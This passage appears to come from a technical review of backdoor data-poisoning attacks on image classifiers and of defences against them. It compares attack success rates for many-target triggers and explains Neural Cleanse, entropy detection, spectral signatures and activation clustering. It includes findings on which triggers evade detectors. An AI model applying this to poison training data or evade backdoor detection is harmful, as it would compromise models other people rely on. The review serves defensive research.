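The attacker's choice of which other classes to poison had little effect on ASR for the 100 classes. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, ASR was 73% when the other 4,500 images were spread over the other 900 classes and 68% when they were concentrated in 100 of those. A defender who checks only the images labelled with a few important classes would therefore leave those classes exposed.

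### From 2,000 to 6,000 classes

The random patches either worked almost perfectly or hardly at all. The network learned them only after about 70 of the 90 passes through the data, once it had begun to overfit, so a victim who stopped training earlier would have avoided the backdoor. This suggests that the network memorised each random patch separately. It learned the related patches gradually throughout training, so stopping early enough to avoid that backdoor would also have left the network much less accurate on clean images.

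For the larger datasets, Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned images at 12,000 and trained ResNet-101 for 60 passes.

| Dataset | Poisoned images per class | Related patches | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-2K | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| ImageNet-4K | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| ImageNet-6K | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The last two results for random patches exactly match chance for 4,000 and 6,000 classes. The success rate of related patches fell more slowly, but they still failed more than half the time on ImageNet-6K. The abstract's phrase "controlling models with up to 6000 classes" somewhat overstates these results.

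The poisoning rate doesn't explain when random patches work. At a rate of about 0.4%, their ASR was 2.1% on ImageNet-1K and 99.98% on ImageNet-2K. The number of poisoned images per class was also similar, at five and six respectively. The threshold may lie between five and six, but ResNet-101 is also much larger than ResNet-18 and may memorise rare patterns more easily.

The effect of the number of classes is clearest in two results for related patches. With two poisoned images per class and a poisoning rate of about 0.15%, ASR was 80% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and 47% on ImageNet-6K, which has 6,000. The larger dataset had six times as many poisoned images, which should have helped the network learn the 30 cells, but those cells also had to distinguish six times as many classes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because Schneider and colleagues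 also changed the victim's network and built the patterns from a different pretrained model, CLIP, which had learned from images and their captions.

They expect that attackers will need to poison an even smaller share of larger datasets. Their experiments don't support this yet, since the attack success rate fell each time the dataset grew while the number of poisoned images stayed the same.

### Fainter triggers

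The patches and blends are easy to see. *IU* describes a successor with less visible triggers. It starts from the same kind of code for each class and links classes whose codes are similar. A neural network that passes information along these links then produces a faint pattern for each class. The network is trained to make patterns that push a pretrained ResNet-18 towards the right class without changing the image too much. At the usual setting, a typical pixel changes by about 8 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 28 for Schneider and colleagues' blends.

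At a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or two images per class, the fainter triggers had an ASR of 72.0% on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-18, compared with 0.4% for the earlier method. However, the 0.4% belongs to the blended triggers alone. Schneider and colleagues' patches reached 80.1% at the same rate, so the newer attack is harder to see but doesn't need less poison. (The abstract of *IU* pairs an ASR of 91.3% with a rate "as low as 0.16%", but the paper's tables give that ASR at 0.62%.)

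The attack needed links between similar classes when the triggers were faint. At a rate of 0.62%, removing all the links cut ASR from 91.3% to 15.1%, while linking too many classes cut it to 77.6%. With the most visible triggers tested, ASR was 83.9% even without links.

The attacker trained the patterns against a pretrained classifier, so they might fool an unpoisoned network too. *IU* reports no result for one, but the vision transformer's results allow a rough check. Its ASR was only 5.1% at the lowest poisoning rate, so the patterns alone can't have fooled it often. They might fool an unpoisoned ResNet-18 more often, since the attacker used a ResNet-18 to make them.

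At higher rates, the transformer's ASR rose to 58% and then 75%, while ResNet-18's reached 86% and 94%. *IU* attributes the gap to differences between the features of transformers and convolutional networks. But the transformer also had a lower clean accuracy, about 61% compared with 70%, and the attack might have worked better with triggers made using another transformer.

The attack was much weaker on CIFAR-10, even with more poisoned images per class.

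| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10, images per class | CIFAR-10, ASR | ImageNet-1K, images per class | ImageNet-1K, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 8 | 23.3% | 2 | 72.0% |
| 0.39% | about 20 | 35.8% | 5 | 85.8% |
| 0.62% | 31 | 72.0% | 8 | 93.8% |

*IU* attributes this to the small number of classes, which leaves each trigger few others to reinforce it. Another explanation is the number of poisoned images, since a rate of 0.16% gives only 80 on CIFAR-10 but about 2,000 on ImageNet-1K, and triggers that share features can benefit from all of them. Ten classes may be enough for related triggers. When Yin and colleagues used Schneider and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.62%, its ASR was above 99%, though their networks were pretrained.

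### One trigger with several targets

An attacker can also reach many classes with a single trigger if the target class depends on the image's true class. The all-to-all attack in BadNets, which made the model classify each digit as the next one, worked this way. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case, in which the attacker divides the classes into $X$ groups and assigns a target to each group. This gives the attacker less control than a separate trigger for every target, because to get the output "ship", the attacker has to start with an image from the group assigned to "ship".

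In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 white square as the trigger, the backdoor was harder to learn when the network had to recognise the image as well as the trigger, especially with little poisoned data.

| Poisoning rate | One target | Five targets | Ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 87.8% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 97.4% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

This comparison is unusually well controlled because only the number of targets changes, not the dataset, network or trigger. However, as with the all-to-all attack on MNIST, adding more poisoned data can't raise the ASR for ten targets much above the network's clean accuracy of about 92%.

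Earlier attacks assigned each class either a random target or the next class in label order. Wang and colleagues grouped similar classes, such as cats and dogs, so that the network has a simpler boundary to learn. They then gave each group a target that looks very different, such as trucks. The table shows the average gain in ASR over the older assignments, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Few targets | Half as many targets as classes | As many targets as classes | Average |
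|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (2 targets) | 9.2 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (10 targets) | 17.5 | 5.7 | 16.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 22.0 (20 targets) | 14.0 | 6.4 | 14.1 |

The gains were larger on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where a random assignment is less likely to be good. Most of the gain came from grouping. In the extended version of the paper (2025), an attack on CIFAR-100 with 20 targets lost 24 points of ASR when the groups were random, but less than one point when only the targets were random. With as many targets as classes, each class is its own group and only the choice of target can help, so the gains in that column are smaller.

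The Tiny ImageNet averages leave out the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, at which neither the old nor the new assignment worked. At that rate there are 500 poisoned images, or 2.5 for each of the 200 original classes. CIFAR-100 also has 2.5 per class at that rate, and Wang and colleagues report no such failure there, so having few poisoned images per class can't be the only reason the attack failed on Tiny ImageNet.

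### Correct labels and separate positions

Class size no longer limits clean-label attacks when every class is a target, because the attacker can poison images from all of them. Yin and colleagues did this in *FFCBA* with a network that adds a faint pattern to each image to strengthen the features of that image's class. At test time, the attacker adds the pattern for a different class.

With 0.4% of the images poisoned, ASR was above 99% on CIFAR-10, the 90 animal classes and the 100 ImageNet classes, for both ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Narcissus, a clean-label attack designed for one target, averaged an ASR of only 11% when Yin and colleagues extended it to several targets. However, part of their own attack's success doesn't depend on the backdoor. On the 100 ImageNet classes, its patterns fooled an unpoisoned VGG-19 30% of the time and an unpoisoned DenseNet-121 27% of the time.

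High resolution can make separate triggers practical again. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen et al., 2025) gave each target class a trigger with its own combination of position and colour channel. The layout fits 12 targets in a 32×32 image, 48 in a 64×64 image and 300 in a 256×256 image. ASR was above 99% on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and 100 ImageNet classes, but the attack poisoned 2.5% to 3% of the data. It would need smaller triggers to fit all thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, and the paper doesn't test this.

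### Defences that expect one target

Schneider and colleagues tried four defences on their backdoored ResNet-18 networks. Fine-tuning continues training on clean images, and fine-pruning does the same after removing filters that clean images don't activate. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Neural attention distillation trains the network to match the inner responses of a fine-tuned copy. Each defence had 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images, and stopped if clean accuracy fell by more than 2%. The table shows by how many points each defence lowered ASR.

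| Defence | Related patches, 2,000 poisoned images | Related patches, 5,000 | Related patches, 8,000 | Random patches, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Neural attention distillation | 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Random patches survived about as well as related ones, so being related can't be what protected the triggers. The strict limit on lost accuracy probably contributed, because Schneider and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor when they allowed a larger loss of accuracy. More clean data also helped remove the backdoor, but removing it completely required about 40% of the training set, or 512,466 images. The fine-pruning result is hard to interpret because the main text gives a pruning rate of 0.1% and the appendix gives 10%. A rate of 0.1%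 would be less than one of the 512 filters in ResNet-18's last convolutional layer.

They also tested STRIP, which mixes an incoming image with others and flags it as possibly triggered if the prediction stays unusually stable. At a false alarm rate of 10% on clean images, STRIP missed 39% of images with the patch trigger and 68% of those with the blend trigger.

The fainter triggers in *IU* also survived fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, which lowered ASR by 3.6 to 7.8 points. Two methods for detecting backdoored models classified all the networks as clean. Of three methods for detecting triggered images, only one did better than chance, and only at the two higher poisoning rates.

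Wang and colleagues show the effect of the number of targets more directly. They tested six defences on CIFAR-10 alone, because Neural Cleanse was too slow with 100 or more classes. At a poisoning rate of 5%, all six cut the ASR of a backdoor with one target from 97% to 12% or less. With ten targets, five left the ASR at 72% or more, while fine-pruning cut it to 6%.

Wang and colleagues argue that many defences assume a backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task. One of the six, anti-backdoor learning, looks for training images that the network learns unusually quickly. When the target depends on an image's original class, the network learns the poisoned images no faster than clean ones. But the attack's resistance also depends on the poisoning rate. At 0.2%, anti-backdoor learning brought ASR below 4% for every number of targets they tested, from two to ten.

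Having several targets isn't enough to defeat these defences. The extended version tests the single-trigger attack and One-to-N against a defence that amplifies signals inside the network and checks whether the predictions stay the same. One-to-N's ASR fell below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets, while the single-trigger attack's fell below 40% only with two. One-to-N in effect combines several ordinary backdoors, and the network can respond to each patch without recognising the rest of the image.

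A model with backdoors to every class can be easy to detect. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tested detectors on CIFAR-10 models whose backdoors targeted all ten classes. It scored each detector by the share of backdoored models it caught minus the share of clean models it wrongly flagged. SODA, which looks for classes that stand out from the rest, scored 0.14 on models with standard training, but the paper's own method scored a perfect 1.00 with four of the five kinds of test input.

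## Detecting a backdoored model by reconstructing its trigger

Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually can't inspect its training images. They have only the network and perhaps some clean test images, which it classifies normally. Trigger inversion needs nothing more. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class. A class that needs a far smaller change than the rest may be the target of a backdoor.

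*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test that many later studies have used. Making a clean network classify every image as a frog should take a large change to the images, because the change has to hide the original object and supply some features of a frog. If the network has a backdoor to "frog", adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger.

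### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how opaque the pattern is at every pixel. Adding them to an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{ijc} = (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ijc} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ijc},$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. At a mask value of 0, the pixel keeps its original colour, and at 1, the pattern replaces it. At 0.5, a pixel with a brightness of 0.2 and a pattern value of 1 becomes 0.6. A real patch either covers a pixel or doesn't, but the values in between let the search adjust the mask gradually.

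For each class $t$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the network's error if $t$ were the correct answer for every altered image. The second term is the size penalty, which adds up the mask over all pixels. Without it, the search could simply paint a picture of the target class over everything. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two, and the program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the altered images end up in class $t$.

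After one search per class, the defender has a mask size $s_k$ for every class $k$. Neural Cleanse then measures how far each size lies from the median size $\tilde{s}$, compared with the typical distance:

$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}_k\,|s_k - \tilde{s}|.$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its anomaly index $a_k$ is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large masks, since they only mean that many pixels must change before the model assigns images to that class.

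### A worked example

The mask sizes in this example are invented. Suppose a defender scans a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor to "frog".

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 62 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Automobile | 71 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Bird | 58 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Cat | 55 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Deer | 66 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 60 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Frog | 9 | 54 | 7.3 |
| Horse | 68 | 5 | 0.7 |
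| Ship | 74 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Truck | 64 | 1 | 0.1 |

The median size is 63 and the median distance from it is 5, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 5, or 7.4. The frog's index is 54/7.4, or 7.3, and every other class is well below 2. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the frog would score less than 3, because its tiny mask would inflate the standard deviation.

A larger trigger is harder to detect. If the smallest mask for "frog" had a size of 45, its index would be 2.4, still high enough to flag the class. At 50 it would be 1.8, and the defender would conclude that the network is clean. The largest mask that can be detected also depends on how much the mask sizes of the other classes vary. If those sizes were twice as far from the median, a mask of 45 would go undetected too.

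A backdoor that targets many classes can go undetected in the same way. If cat, bird, deer and dog also had triggers, with masks of about 10, half the masks would be tiny. The median would then fall between the two groups, and every class would have an index below 1.5.

### Results on digits, signs and faces

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. For four of them, they poisoned the training data with a white square in the bottom right corner, at rates of 10% to 20%. The other two came from the Trojan Attack, an earlier method that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. Those two networks classify 224×224 images of faces into 2,622 classes. ImageNet-1K models usually take images of the same size but have 1,000 classes.

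| Dataset and trigger | Classes | Input size | Trigger size in pixels | Reconstructed mask size | Clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 10 | 28×28 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs, square | 43 | 32×32 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face, square | 1,283 | 55×47 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces), square | 65 | 224×224 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| VGG-Face, Trojan Attack square | 2,622 | 224×224 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
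| VGG-Face, Trojan Attack watermark | 2,622 | 224×224 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3 for the true target class, and no class in their clean counterparts had one above 2. The search can therefore work on networks with thousands of classes or large images. But faces are more alike than the photographs in ImageNet, so the results may not carry over, and there were too few clean networks to estimate reliably how often Neural Cleanse flags one by mistake.

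The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 97.5% of images, even when they looked nothing like the originals. For the three datasets with small images, the reconstructed mask was 75% to 92% of the original trigger's size. For PubFig it was 30%. For the Trojan Attack networks it was 9% and 16%, and the mask was in a different part of the image from the original trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network may not learn a trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

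### The cost of one search per class

On YouTube Face, each search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. A full scan of a VGG-Face network could take up to 17 days, or about 560 seconds per class. This is 38 times as long per class, presumably because the images and the network are much larger. At that rate per class, scanning an ImageNet-1K classifier would take six and a half days on the same 2019 hardware.

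Wang and colleagues shortened the search by stopping after about ten rounds, when the ranking of classes by mask size had settled but the masks were still far from final. They then ran the full search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random, which they needed to estimate the normal spread. On YouTube Face, this cut the time to 1.3 hours, still identified the target, and flagged nine clean classes instead of 23. The saving is a constant factor, though, since every class still needs the first ten rounds.

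Computing time rises much faster with the number of classes if the trigger works only on images from one source class, as in many of the early MNIST attacks. A search for a mask that works on every image may then miss the backdoor, so the defender has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. Wang and colleagues did this successfully on MNIST, which has 90 pairs. ImageNet-1K has 999,000 pairs, and searching them all at 560 seconds each would take almost 18 years. Wang and colleagues suggested testing groups of classes together to reduce the number of searches, but left this for later work.

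### How scale affects false alarms

With more classes, at least one clean class is more likely to look like an outlier. If the mask sizes of clean classes are independent and normally distributed, each class has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. The table shows the effect on a clean model and the size of each search, which must set one mask value and one or three colour values per pixel.

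| Dataset | Searches | Values to set in each search | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1,568 | 0.2 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4,096 | 0.2 | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4,096 | 2.3 | 90% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 16,384 | 4.6 | 99% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 200,704 | 23 | almost 100% |

A threshold of 2 would thus be useless on ImageNet-1K. Limiting false alarms to 5% of clean models would require a threshold of about 2.6 for ten classes and 3.9 for a thousand. For YouTube Face, which has 1,283 classes, the threshold would be 3.94. The backdoored YouTube Face network scored 3.92, so a defender who corrected for the number of classes would have narrowly missed it.

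Real mask sizes only roughly follow this calculation. It predicts 29 false flags for 1,283 classes, but Wang and colleagues found 23 in the backdoored YouTube Face network and none in the clean one. Mask sizes can't be negative, so their distribution may have a shorter tail on the small side than a normal distribution.

Having more classes can also help the defender. Wang and colleagues argue that with more classes, moving all images into one class takes a larger change, so larger triggers can still be detected. They could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. The largest patch Abad and colleagues used in 2023 covered 0.64%, so trigger size probably doesn't limit the detection of ordinary patches.

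An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor by adding others also needs more of them when there are more classes. Neural Cleanse still worked with up to three infected classes on MNIST, about eight on the traffic signs, 24 on PubFig and 375 on YouTube Face, which is between 19% and 37% of the classes in each dataset. Planting that many separate triggers is difficult, and on YouTube Face the average ASR dropped noticeably once more than about 200 classes had one. However, the related triggers of Schneider and colleagues reached most ImageNet-1K classes, and such a network may have no normal classes left to compare the infected ones with.

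On the traffic signs, the search reconstructed the correct trigger for every infected class, even when too many classes were infected for the outlier test to work. A defender could notice that nearly all the masks are suspiciously small, or look at the reconstructed patterns, but both require some idea of what a clean network's masks should look like.

### One search for all classes

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, removed the need for a separate search for each class. If a trigger sends every image to the same class, the network's outputs for all triggered images should be almost identical, whichever class that is. Their method therefore searches for a patch that makes the outputs as similar as possible:

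$$\min_{\Delta,\,\alpha}\ \sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j} \lVert f(x'_j) - f(x'_k) \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_{u,v} |\alpha_{uv}|.$$

Here, $f$ gives the network's probabilities for all classes, $x'_j$ is image $j$ with the patch, and $\alpha$ is the patch's opacity at each pixel, which serves as the mask. The images don't need labels.

The method then adds the patch it has found to the defender's images and counts the predicted classes. If $p_i$ is the share of images that the network assigns to class $i$, the score is the entropy

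$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The score is 0 if the model assigns every image to one class and $\log_2 C$ if it spreads the images evenly over all $C$ classes, which is about 3.3 for ten classes and 10 for a thousand. A low score means the search has found a trigger.

Unlike the anomaly index, this score doesn't depend on comparing classes with one another, and the threshold follows from an assumption about the attack. If the trigger works on at least 99% of images, the entropy is highest when the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other classes:

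$$H \le -0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 \frac{0.01}{C - 1}.$$

The limit is 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and 0.13 for the 43 traffic signs. It would be only 0.18 for a thousand classes, so the threshold hardly needs to change as the number of classes grows. A weaker backdoor requires a higher threshold. At an ASR of 80%, about what patches achieved on ImageNet-1K in Abad and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the limit for a thousand classes would be 2.7, still far below the maximum of 10.

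Harikumar and colleagues compared their method with Neural Cleanse on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks for each of two datasets. All the networks were small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The triggers were patches of random colours, from 2×2 to 8×8 pixels, that worked anywhere in the image. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

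| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse index, clean networks | 0.68 to 2.56 | 0.73 to 23.30 |
| Neural Cleanse index, backdoored networks | 22.98 to 244.94 | 11.64 to 71.08 |
| Neural Cleanse, F1 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Entropy, clean networks | 2.55 to 3.32 | 4.85 to 5.04 |
| Entropy, backdoored networks | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.011 |
| Entropy method, F1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

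Every backdoored network had an anomaly index far above 2, so all of Neural Cleanse's errors must have been false alarms. Judging from the F1 scores, it flagged about four of the 50 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and 47 of the 50 on the traffic signs. A higher threshold would have prevented the false alarms on CIFAR-10, but no threshold could have completely separated clean from backdoored networks on the traffic signs, because some clean networks scored higher than some backdoored ones.

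This is a fairly well-controlled comparison of datasets, since the image size and network design were the same. The number of classes probably explains part of the difference, but not all. The chance calculation predicts false alarms in 63% of clean networks with 43 classes, well short of the 94% observed, and it doesn't predict an index as high as 23. Some signs may be much easier to imitate than others. Wang and colleagues had no false alarm on clean traffic-sign networks, but they tested only one, and it had six convolutional layers instead of two.

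The single search took about two hours for ten traffic-sign networks, while Neural Cleanse took more than nine. Neural Cleanse runs 43 searches, one per class, but each takes about a tenth as long as the single search. With only ten classes, the single search might therefore be no faster. With a thousand, it could be about a hundred times as fast, but only if the search doesn't become harder as classes and pixels are added. Harikumar and colleagues didn't test any images larger than 32×32.

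The method would also miss a single trigger that sends each class to a different target, as in the all-to-all attack on MNIST. The outputs for triggered images remain varied, so the true trigger would have a high entropy, like that of a harmless patch. Neural Cleanse has much the same problem, since no single class receives all the triggered images.

### Differences between architectures

In their 2023 experiments, Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the strongest version of each of their attacks on CIFAR-10: the large green patch in the middle of the image, WaNet's warp and SSBA's hidden text.

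| Trigger | ResNet-152 | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | detected, correct target | detected, correct target | detected, wrong target | missed |
| WaNet | detected, target not identified | missed | missed | detected, target not identified |
| SSBA | detected, several targets named | detected, several targets named | missed | detected, several targets named |

Neural Cleanse flagged the network in eight of the twelve combinations but identified the correct target and no other class in only two. The outlier test sometimes flags clean networks too, so when it identifies the wrong class, as with the patch on GoogLeNet, it may have detected a natural quirk of the network and missed the backdoor. Abad and colleagues don't report results for clean networks, which would show how often this happens.

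Neural Cleanse missed the patch only on VGG-19, usually the easiest of the four networks to backdoor, and identified the correct target on AlexNet, usually the most resistant. Which networks were hardest to check also depended on the trigger, since Neural Cleanse flagged VGG-19 for the two subtler attacks.

The poor results for WaNet are to be expected, because its warp moves existing pixels, while a mask and a pattern replace pixels with fixed colours. No fixed pattern can reproduce a warp on every image. SSBA causes a similar problem because its trigger varies between images. WaNet was also a weak attack in these experiments, so there may have been little for a search to find in some networks.

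AlexNet learned the backdoor in every layer, while the other three networks learned it only in the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers. A search for the trigger could turn out quite differently for this reason alone, so these results are limited evidence about the effect of architecture.

In 2025, Abad and colleagues tested the detectors Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN on ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. Unicorn extends trigger inversion to more kinds of trigger, and BAN looks for backdoors by adding noise to a network's neurons. The researchers ran Neural Cleanse and BAN on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but Unicorn only on CIFAR-100 because its code doesn't accept greyscale images.

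The detectors recognised successful patch backdoors on all the architectures. They also recognised successful backdoors from AdvDoor, a dirty-label attack whose trigger is a pattern optimised to fool networks. Narcissus, the clean-label attack, evaded them even when it worked, as it did on CIFAR-100, where its average ASR on ResNet-18 without a defence was 84%. Neither Narcissus nor AdvDoor worked on MNIST, so there was no effective backdoor to detect.

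On average, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Abad and colleagues see this as a reason not to rely only on ResNet, the most common choice in papers on defences. The difference is small, though, and the type of attack mattered more than the architecture.

The 2025 study reports no tests of these detectors on clean networks. This is a particular problem for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-100, where the chance calculation suggests that a threshold of 2 would flag about 90% of clean networks. A high detection rate would then be little evidence that the method can tell poisoned networks from clean ones. The study also didn't test these detectors on ImageNet-1K, although it used that dataset for other defences. Two other model detectors missed the many-target backdoors in *IU* on ImageNet-1K, but a backdoor with one target should be easier to find.

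### Natural triggers and the TrojAI programme

Even a perfect search can produce false alarms, because a clean network may have a weakness that works like a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these weaknesses "natural trojans". If nearly all the cows in the training set stand on grass, the network may learn to associate grass with cows. Adding a patch of green texture to other pictures could then make the network more likely to label them "cow", although nobody poisoned the data.

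Harikumar and colleagues found nothing of this kind strong enough to make their entropy score misclassify any of their 100 clean networks, but their networks and images were small. Higher-resolution photographs contain more background and texture, and ImageNet-1K has many more classes that might be linked to a particular background or texture. Yin and colleagues' faint patterns, for instance, worked on some images even in unpoisoned networks. The patterns' success rate was far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, but Yin and colleagues did not design them as universal triggers for clean networks.

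Wang and colleagues argue that a false alarm of this kind is still useful because it reveals a class that an attacker could exploit even without a backdoor. That is a good reason to repair the network, but not to accuse its supplier of planting one.

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents and eventually large language models. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

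The two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a network's weights without running it on any images. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on smaller models, and only when the defender had reference models. In large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion needed much more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially on larger models.

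This suggests that larger networks hinder both approaches. Trigger inversion is limited mainly by the computation its search needs, which better methods or hardware can reduce, whereas weight analysis has a weaker signal to detect. The finding summarises rounds that differed in task and model type as well as size, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making an image classifier larger.

Some detectors, such as Universal Litmus Patterns, learn from reference models, both clean and backdoored. Harikumar and colleagues had already criticised this approach because the training can't cover every kind of trigger and model. Similarly, TrojAI detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

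TrojAI focused on checking trained models because organisations often get them from suppliers without seeing the training data. It did only limited work on methods that search the training data for poisoned images.

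## Finding poisoned images in the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned images, remove them and train a new network. Of the defences in the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed in 2025, nearly 60% instead work on a trained model, about a third change the training process, and fewer than 5% clean the data before training or combine several stages. Filters that search the training data usually need a network trained on it first, because poisoned images stand out more clearly in the latent features than in the pixels.

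### Spectral signatures

One of the oldest filters comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, by Tran, Li and Mądry. The defender trains a network on all the data, poison included, then takes the classes one at a time:

1. Run every image with that label through the network and record its latent features $r_i$ at a late layer.
2. Subtract the average features of the class, $\bar{r}$, from each image's features.
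3. Find the direction $v$ in which the resulting features vary most.
4. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of images that the attacker could have poisoned.

The defender then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

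Suppose a class has ten genuine images at position 0 along $v$ and one poisoned image at position 11. The average is 1, so the score, which is the squared distance from the average, is 1 for each genuine image and 100 for the poisoned one. The poisoned image should lie far from the others because the trigger alone predicts the label, so training strengthens the network's response to the trigger. When Tran and colleagues added car images with the trigger to the cat class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the widest direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same procedure on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

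The method comes with a guarantee, but only if poison makes up less than half of the class. Let $s$ be poison's share of the class, $D$ the distance between the average features of the genuine and poisoned images, and $\sigma$ a limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. If

$$D^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{s},$$

then some cut-off along $v$ separates the groups almost completely. Fewer than a share $s$ of the genuine images lie beyond it, and fewer than a share $s$ of the poisoned images lie within it. When poison is 9% of the class, $D$ has to be about 8 standard deviations. At 1%, it has to be about 24. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may also work with smaller gaps.

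Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, using a single coloured pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. They poisoned 250 or 500 images, which they describe as 5% or 10%, measured against the 5,000 genuine images in the target class. This is only about 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset.

With 500 poisoned images, the filter missed at most seven. With 250, it missed up to 57, but in that case the network had learned the backdoor poorly, with an ASR of 74%. Whenever the ASR was above 95%, the filter missed at most one of the 250. After retraining, the ASR was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. Results on a VGG network were similar.

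Detection also worked when the target class was varied. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class and poisoned it with images of cars, and the filter removed every poisoned image. This is weak evidence that the filter could work on ImageNet, whose classes contain more varied photographs than CIFAR-10's, because the merged class contained only two kinds of animal.

### Activation clustering

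*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also compares the latent features of images with the same label. It compresses the features from the last hidden layer to ten numbers per image, then uses k-means to divide each class into two groups.

K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The simplest clue is their relative size. In these experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in poisoned classes one group usually made up about the same share of the class as the poisoned images did. A slower check is to train another network without the suspicious group and use it to classify the images in that group. The new network should classify genuine 4s as 4s and poisoned 3s labeled "4" as 3s.

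On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's activations put 99.97% of images in the correct group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On American traffic signs, clustering the activations made no errors with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned.

Both filters can fail when the poisoned images don't form a cluster that can be separated from the clean ones. Saha and colleagues found that spectral signatures detected none of their 100 hidden-trigger images for most pairs of classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports the same problem for clustering when triggers are subtle.

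### When poison outnumbers the genuine images

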